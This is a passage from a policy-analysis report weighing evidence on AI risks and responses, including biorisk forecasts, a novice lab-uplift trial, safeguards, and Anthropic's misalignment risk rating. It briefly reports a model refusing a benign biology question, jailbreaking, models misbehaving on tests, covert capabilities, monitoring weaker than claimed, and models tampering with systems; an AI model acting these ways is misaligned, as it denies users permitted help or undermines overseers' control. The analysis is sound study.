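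Until then, the argument rested on little data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as at an early stage and often speculative. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

### Two scenarios

The main forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then again under various assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

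| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (overall forecast) | 0.3% |
| First scenario: in early 2026, AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Second scenario: AI enables half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus | 1.25% |
| Second scenario, with safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% applies only to the second scenario. It isn't an estimate of what safeguards would achieve if AI merely passed the test, so it would be wrong to say that experts expect safeguards to cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

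In the first scenario, an AI system gets a good score, and the experts have to work out what would follow. In the second, AI has already changed what ordinary people can do. The median estimate is slightly lower for the second scenario, even though it sounds much worse. The difference is small enough to be noise, but experts may also have taken a high score as a sign of more generally capable AI.

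### The test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. Most participants in the study thought AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, then made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the capability forecasts described earlier also underestimated the pace of progress. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) adds that the leading model outperformed 94% of individual virologists, even in their own specialities.

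An expert who gave both of the first two figures in the table can have given this result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, her entire overall forecast. Once AI passed the test, she should have raised her forecast to 1.5%, unless she had learned something reassuring in the meantime.

A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found no sign of such a rise. They questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some time after August 2025. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

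These were different people, and some may not have known about the test result. But passing the test may also have seemed less alarming once it had happened. Before then, someone imagining an AI that beats top virologists might have pictured a system that could coach anyone through anything. By the summer of 2025, people could use the real system, a chatbot that still made mistakes. Only a repeat survey of the original experts could show how many changed their minds for this reason. If many did, the 1.5% was a forecast about the system they had imagined rather than about any AI that passed the test.

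### The laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the next step directly. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Between June and August 2025, they had 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempt basic tasks of the kind involved in building a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, in a laboratory that already had everything they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

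The researchers used models without their usual safety filters, so the trial comes close to measuring consequences with no response in place, at least for the first step, which runs from what a model knows to what a beginner can do with it.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues had asked their respondents to predict them.

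| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant, but the superforecasters' medians came closest, the virologists' were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was at first.

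Forecasters had thus underestimated the test result and overestimated the practical effect. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, though both groups included biosecurity experts and superforecasters. Opposite errors like these can cancel, so someone who tracked only the median forecast of an epidemic would have seen 0.3% in both surveys and might have concluded that nothing important had happened between them.

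How firmly the trial contradicts the forecasts depends on which number you look at. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in success rates. If people with AI had a 16% chance of success, as the median superforecaster expected, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes less than once in 200 trials.

The comparison between the two groups is much weaker evidence, because one or two lucky participants could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the data from every task after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.35. That range includes the doubling that superforecasters expected. The virologists were the most wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but their forecasts implied a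 ratio of 1.3, the same as the trial's estimate.

AI probably did help a little. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without it. The AI group also did better on three of the other four tasks, though by smaller margins, and on nearly all the intermediate steps. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

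### From skill to epidemic

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's result and asked again about the risk of an epidemic. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted that result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

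So respondents changed their view of the risk only slightly after a result that surprised most of them. Their forecasts did move closer together, whereas the two sides in the adversarial collaboration had stayed apart after months of argument. The middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, a 200-fold range, and was much narrower in the second, though by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

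Respondents also said how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it, the median forecast of an epidemic would be 0.7%. If half of the people succeeded, it would be 1.3%. That is almost the same as the 1.25% that experts in the earlier study gave when they imagined half of non-experts acquiring a dangerous skill. The two surveys had different respondents and considered different skills, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that people hold fairly steady views about how much a given level of skill adds to the risk, and are much less sure whether AI will provide that skill.

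In all these answers the risk rises by less than the skill does. Righetti (2025) offers a possible explanation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His model, which covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus by the chance that one of them tries, escapes detection and starts an epidemic. If AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make such a virus and also helps them plan, the number of capable people in the model rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to try than trained biologists.

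Hardly anyone has ever tried, so the model's figures for intent are mostly judgement. The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Eleven reviewers who put in their own numbers got a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Laboratory trials can't narrow the uncertainty about intent, because they only test what people are able to do.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

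At first, the trial's result looks like a clear case of a capability that didn't carry over into consequences. The models could answer expert questions, but the beginners had to do the lab work themselves, and that takes know-how that comes only from practice, which scientists call *tacit knowledge*.

Zhang and colleagues' study, which involved no laboratory work, seems to support this reading. They gave 57 people with little biology experience problems that could be solved on a screen, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Models of much the same generation therefore helped beginners a great deal on screen but very little in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that uplift may be substantially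 greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

But the models' advice was also worse than their test scores suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They looked at one core task whose first step, planning, can be done entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got this step right. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor lab technique appeared to be the main obstacle.

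The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Some people with bad plans would no doubt have failed even with good ones, and careful people may be better at both planning and lab work, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general.

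The reason people failed determines whether the gap belongs under capability or consequences. If they failed because they lacked manual skill, the gap is in consequences, and better models may not close it for years. If they failed because the models gave wrong advice, part of the gap was in capability, and the virology test overstated what the models could do for someone who didn't know what to ask. A new model can fix that part without any improvement in people's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

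The forecasters may now be wrong in the other direction. After seeing the 2025 result, they expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis appeared. Still, people need more than a good plan for one task to complete all three. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at another core task, and the reanalysis of the planning step doesn't show that better advice would have helped them there.

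### Other people and newer models

The trial's results apply mainly to people like those it tested, who had little experience and only eight weeks. They didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, which made the trial easier than real life. But a determined person could take longer and get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect in real life.

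People with some training may gain more than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and notice a bad answer. In a written exercise that Anthropic ran for its Mythos preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plan wasn't fully workable. This difference is much clearer than the one in the laboratory trial, but it comes from plans on paper, where beginners also gained most. A laboratory trial of trained people would be more informative but harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and it isn't obvious how to define success at something new.

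Another developer's assessment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which a small number of beginners spent five hours on a written plan using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Those using Beam got lower scores. This is some evidence that releasing Beam adds little danger when Kimi K3 is already available. The test did not measure how much either model helps compared with using the internet alone, which is the comparison Hong and colleagues made.

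Two other routes from AI to an epidemic don't depend on a novice succeeding at lab work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an automated laboratory in Shanghai where AI plans experiments from a written request and runs the equipment. People still have to stock and repair it, and nobody has measured how much it would help a novice. But if such laboratories spread, a user's lack of practice will matter less. The other route is an accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to do more ambitious biological work, which may raise the number of accidents. Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidental releases, so a respondent could reasonably have disregarded the trial and still worried about accidents.

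### How much would safeguards help?

The study combines several safeguards. Developers would have to keep their most capable models closed, meaning outsiders could not download them, and protect them against *jailbreaking*, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

In the second scenario, this package lowers the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. That removes about two-thirds of the risk, and nearly nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% overall forecast. Both fractions are estimates of efficacy, because the experts assumed that the package was in place. In the earlier formula, *e* is 0.68 and *f* is 1. With an even chance of adoption, the risk in that scenario would be about 0.8%.

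Adoption has been limited. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that safeguards on leading models in the United States are mostly voluntary, and that DNA screening is not required across the whole private market. Very capable open models, such as Kimi K3, can also be downloaded. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of today's risk, because it depends on a set of rules that isn't in place.

The evidence on whether model safeguards work is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models despite the safeguards. But in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with specialist biology software and found that the leading closed models often refused or a separate filter blocked them, especially when a task involved viruses. Safeguards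 may have improved between the two studies, or the requests in the second may have looked more suspicious. Frequent refusals also don't show how well a safeguard works against someone who keeps trying.

Refusals also hinder legitimate research. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biologist describes asking several models a question about a diagnostic method in September. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four open models answered. This was one question on one day, but it illustrates why the experts' package included closed models, since a refusal achieves little if another model will answer.

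Some responses fall outside the package. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Better resilience could reduce deaths from an outbreak whether or not AI helped cause it, but the 0.4% figure does not include this effect.

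No event has tested the experts' figures for safeguards, and a single year could hardly do so, because the chance that 2028 passes without such an event is about 99% whether the risk is 1.25% or 0.4%. A trial could at least test the part that concerns AI models. Hong and colleagues switched the filters off for everyone in the AI group. A repeat could add a third group whose models have the filters on and compare how far each group gets. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but its co-author at METR points out that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

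## How much is known about which responses would work?

Few proposals for dealing with AI come with a number like the one biology experts gave for their package of safeguards. The case for a response is usually an argument and a list of people who agree with it. The best evidence that a response works is a *measured effect*, found by trying the response and comparing the result with what happens without it. The next best is a *forecast effect*, an estimate of how much the response would change things. The weakest is *approval*, where experts say that people should adopt a response but not how much good it would do.

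Feasibility is a separate matter. Governments can keep an untested policy in force for years, and a well-tested one may never get a vote.

| Response | Best evidence of efficacy | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance for displaced workers | Measured, among people who lost jobs to foreign trade | Economists give a broader version a 10% chance by the end of 2026 |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Forecast | Economists give it a 10% chance by the end of 2026 |
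| Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics | Forecast | Partly adopted, mostly voluntary |
| Removing hacking material from training | Measured, but only on a test | One developer has done it |
| Training models in ethical reasoning | Measured, but only on tests | Within a developer's own control |
| Controls on chip exports | Forecast, reportedly by one affected company | In force |
| Audits and risk assessments before release | Mostly approval | Some developers already do them |

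### Six economic policies

In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues collected separate answers on efficacy, approval and feasibility for six policies.

| Policy | What it would do | How the government would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | Up to $25,000 a year for training, for up to two years, after a job loss in an industry at high risk of automation | 0.5% payroll tax |
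| Expanded unemployment insurance | 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months after such a job loss, and half the difference for two years if the next job pays less | Higher payroll tax on employers |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 15% value-added tax |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | About $120 billion a year of federal money for AI research and infrastructure | 0.7% value-added tax |
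| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy electricity use for AI, paid out to consumers | Raises its own revenue |
| Job guarantee | A job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | 0.5% value-added tax |

Respondents estimated what each policy would do to US growth and workforce participation if it were in place on its own, leaving aside the politics of adopting it. They also said whether they supported it and how likely the US was to adopt it or something similar by the end of 2026. The effects below are economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points. In each pair, the first figure is the overall forecast and the second assumes rapid AI progress.

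| Policy | Growth | Participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' median chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% | 10% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% | 10% |
| Universal basic income | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% | 15% |
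| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 6.6% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% | 0.8% |

Economists' support for a policy does not follow the effect they forecast for it. Without any of these policies, the median economist expected participation in 2030 to be 61% overall and 60% if AI progress is rapid. Economists forecast that a job guarantee would add two points in the rapid case, more than offsetting the one-point drop, but they like it least of the policies. Many described it as expensive make-work that would draw people away from more productive jobs.

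The public supports the job guarantee far more than economists do, but doesn't expect much more from it. The median member of the public forecast a two-point rise in participation, with or without rapid progress, and 0.1 points of extra growth. The gap in support between 13.7% and 57.1% must mostly reflect other things, such as how much people value a guaranteed job or what they think it would do to the rest of the economy. Economists expect expanded unemployment insurance to do nothing for growth or participation, but most support it, some because it would steady people's incomes. Whether a policy works depends on its aim, and the survey measured only two possible aims, growth and participation.

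The forecast effects are also small. Retraining would add 0.1 points to growth, while rapid AI progress would add 0.8 to the median economist's overall forecast. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did. The government AI project has the largest forecast effect on growth, but some economists thought it would only replace existing company spending. Five large technology companies invested about $448 billion in 2025, almost four times the project's yearly budget. Superforecasters expected the project to add 0.1 points to growth overall, and only 21.1% supported it.

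As with other estimates of how well a response would work, nobody will be able to score these forecasts. Karger and colleagues paid respondents for their time and gave prizes for the best written explanations, so respondents had no financial reason to give an accurate number rather than a conventional one.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), whom Karger and colleagues cite, measured the effect of wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The insurance makes up part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. They compared workers just above and just below the eligibility age, who should otherwise be much alike. The insurance shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, or nearly four months, and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. It also paid for itself once they counted its effects on public finances.

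This is evidence for expanded unemployment insurance, which includes wage insurance, but not for retraining, the policy economists favoured most. It is also consistent with the forecast that expanded insurance would leave participation unchanged, since participation includes job-seekers and finding a job four months sooner doesn't affect it. But the result may not apply to AI. People who lose their jobs to imports can often move to employers who are still hiring, and there may be fewer of those employers if AI reduces demand for many occupations at once.

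Every group gave every policy a low chance of being adopted by the end of 2026. Superforecasters were the most doubtful, with medians from 0% for the job guarantee to 5% for the government AI project. The public's medians ran from 5% to 23%. But the deadline was less than a year and a half away when respondents answered, and many thought that rapid AI progress would make adoption more likely later, especially for safety-net policies such as a basic income. Someone could consistently give a basic income a 0.4% chance by the deadline and think it inevitable once AI has replaced most workers.

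### Surveys that ask only for agreement

Economists can approve of a policy they expect to have no effect and oppose one they expect to work, so approval in other surveys is also a poor guide to efficacy. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how far 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed with 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. The average response to every statement was agreement. Several statements had 98% agreement, including those calling for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders.

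A company with the budget for five of the 50 practices couldn't tell from the survey which five to choose. An expert might agree with a practice because it would prevent a disaster, or because it is cheap and can't do much harm. The survey is more useful for judging feasibility. If people who work at AI companies accept that outsiders should audit their models, one obstacle to audits is smaller than it might have been.

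Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring effectiveness in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible 27 measures would be. The three that did best across four areas of risk were reporting of safety incidents, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of experts agreed that these would be effective. The survey ranks the measures but still doesn't show how much each would reduce risk, because "effective" could mean a 5% reduction to one expert and a 50% reduction to another.

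The biological-risk study is the clearest example of a survey that collected numerical estimates of risk, which a government can compare with the cost of the safeguards. But the experts judged the safeguards only as a package. If DNA screening provides nearly all the benefit, a government could achieve almost as much without restricting open models. If it provides hardly any, screening alone would be a waste of effort. The survey could have distinguished between these cases by also asking for the risk with each safeguard alone.

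Researchers may avoid asking how much a response would reduce risk because the answers would look more precise than anyone's knowledge. An expert who can't say whether audits would remove 5% or 50% of the risk can still sincerely agree that companies should be audited. But a range from 5% to 50% would be more informative than "strongly agree" because it would show policymakers how little the expert knows.

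### Three responses that people have tried

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried to make a model less dangerous by removing hacking data from its training before releasing the weights. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines. A developer can block suspicious users of a model it hosts, but not people who have downloaded the weights, so a change like this has to come before release.

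With hacking material left out of its training, the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the omission removed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain that the full training would have produced. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot AI was trying to improve. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

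The 9.5-point reduction may matter more than it appears to. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the share failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the extra failures may include the hardest and most damaging attacks. But the test measures ability, and nobody has measured whether criminals do less harm with this model than they would have with the other version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch, but also notes that outsiders couldn't check Moonshot's results before the company released the weights. They can now test the released model, but not the version that scored 90.5%, which apparently only Moonshot has.

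Feasibility is less in doubt, at least for a company that wants to leave out hacking material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot acted as fear of AI-powered cyberattacks grew. The coding score suggests that the company didn't have to give up much of what its customers pay for. A competitor could still decide to keep the hacking material in.

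Anthropic has tested ways to change a model's inclinations rather than its abilities. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

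The same good test result can come from training that carries over to new situations or from training that doesn't, just as a pupil can pass an exam by understanding the subject or by memorising past papers. A developer who reports only the test result hasn't shown which kind of training it used. The May experiments measured an effect with a proper comparison, which is more evidence than most responses have, but they used older models and artificial situations, and the company was judging its own methods. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment suggests that the methods that worked better in the May experiments haven't solved the problem.

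By contrast, there is strong evidence that controls on computer chips are feasible, but very little that they work. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still use such chips in data centres outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips abroad.

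That is a secondhand forecast from a company with a stake in the matter. Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to discourage further controls or play it down to reassure investors. By its own account, its models came close to the best American ones on some coding tests after four years of controls. Those results don't settle the question either, because nobody knows how good the models would have been with all the chips Moonshot wanted.

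If the forecast is right and the controls delay a dangerous capability in Chinese models by six months, the delay itself prevents harm only during those months. Any lasting benefit depends on what people do with the time, such as repairing vulnerable software or finding better ways to train models. Estimating how much the controls reduce risk therefore requires estimates of both the delay and the work done during it.

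### A low rating that depends on limited models

An AI company should be able to test its own safeguards more directly than a government can test export controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its low rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings with eight claims, six of which can be matched to components. "Covert capabilities" are, roughly, abilities to do harm unnoticed.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement | Component |
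|---|---|---|
| Whether the models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Capability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Consequence |
| Whether the models have severe, unknown misalignment in all situations | Very unlikely | Consequence |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment in some situations | Low | Consequence |
| Whether the company would mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or limited to some situations | Likely | Response (efficacy) |
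| Whether it would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment in all situations | Somewhat likely | Response (efficacy) |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They agreed with the low rating mainly for the reason in the first row, not because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

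The review offers expert judgement and did not test the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but they say it removed nothing and that they didn't change any of their conclusions.

How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one and has a tendency to do so, as well as safeguards that fail. Two hypothetical companies might reach the same rating for different reasons.

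| | Model is able | It has the tendency | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company B | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Both companies can truthfully report a risk of 0.1%. If Company A's next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, and its training and safeguards are exactly as good as before, the company's risk rises to 10%. Company B already has such a model, so further progress doesn't raise its risk in the same way. It still has to keep testing, because a more capable model may behave differently or be harder to monitor.

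METR judges Anthropic to be closer to Company A, though nobody has estimated the numbers. Limited capability is a good reason to call today's risk low, but those limits aren't the result of Anthropic making its models safe, and the company is working to make the models more capable.

The rating described models as they stood on 15 July 2026. By November, Anthropic's best published score on the Remote Labor Index had more than doubled. Freelance work is not the ability that matters most for a catastrophe, but the rise shows how quickly an account of what models can't do may become outdated. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company has already raised its rating for hazards such as models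 tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models.

### Planning without knowing the date

A response that works against today's models may fail against stronger ones, and one that takes ten years to build may arrive too late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should therefore prepare for a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether AI progress will be fast or slow. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred. Transformative AI here means roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

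Even people known for expecting AI soon are very unsure when it will arrive. Ord cites the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His forecast gives a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones.

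Ord warns that a minister might misuse this uncertainty by picking whichever date suits her, since experts can't rule it out, or by waiting until the experts agree. They probably won't agree until the events are under way, when only crude responses will still be possible. He recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it.

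An invented example shows how this affects the choice of response. A quick measure, such as an agreement with today's leading companies, would remove 30% of the risk if AI arrives this term but only 5% if it arrives later, when other companies may be in the lead. A slow measure, such as training a new profession of inspectors, would remove none of the risk if AI arrives this term and 30% if it arrives later. A steady measure would remove 20% whenever AI arrives. The first column of results uses Kokotajlo's probabilities and assumes AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. The second assumes it is twice as dangerous if it arrives this term.

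| Measure | This term | Later | Average reduction | Average if early arrival is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 30% | 5% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
| Slow | 0% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Steady | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Before counting the extra danger of early arrival, the slow measure does best, even using the forecast of someone known for short timelines, who still puts a 72% probability on arrival in later terms. When that danger is included, the steady measure does best overall, although it is never the best choice for any particular date. A government that can afford two measures might do better still by combining the quick and slow ones.

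Ord thinks most of the world does too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Early safety work also has an advantage because fewer people are doing it now than will be later. Weighing these points, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time.

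Long timelines also weaken the case for measures designed around present conditions. Ord argues that chip controls might slow Chinese developers if transformative AI arrives soon, but that by 2035 China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and could end up ahead. If he is right, whether the policy helps or harms depends on when transformative AI arrives. Moonshot's reported forecast covers only the next few releases, so it has no bearing on that question.

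The economic survey offers a rough check on which policies would help in different scenarios. Of the six policies, the economists forecast that only retraining would raise both growth and participation with or without rapid AI progress. However, these forecasts are for 2030, before the most extreme scenarios would have had much time to unfold.

Another way to prepare for a range of possible dates is to decide in advance what will trigger a response. Unemployment insurance for workers displaced by automation costs little if automation displaces few people and expands by itself if it displaces many. AI companies' if–then rules follow the same principle. They work without a prediction of when a model will reach a threshold, as long as someone notices when it does.

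That is already proving difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic supplied much more non-public information for this second review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which version applies as well as on the model's capabilities.

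## Where does the three-way split break down?

Most thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks concern abilities that a company can test for. Anthropic also has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when its AI improves, or looks set to improve, at twice the best sustained pace from before AI did much of the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Using AI inside a company is adoption, which counts as a consequence under the definitions given earlier. But here the result is more capable AI, so the threshold doesn't fit neatly under capabilities or consequences.

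### AI that speeds up AI research

The UK government's AI Security Institute describes, in its *Technical primer*, a possible feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways this can happen. AI can learn to do research tasks it couldn't do before. It can also become able to do the same tasks with less computing power, so a company can run more automated researchers on the chips it already has.

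There is now some evidence of the loop inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of research using internal data and staff interviews, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

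Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that individual researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. AI also improves because companies use more computing power, so to double overall progress, researchers would have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, though such impressions are weak evidence. If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in labour produces only a twofold gain in progress, much as a large increase in code produced a small increase in software releases.

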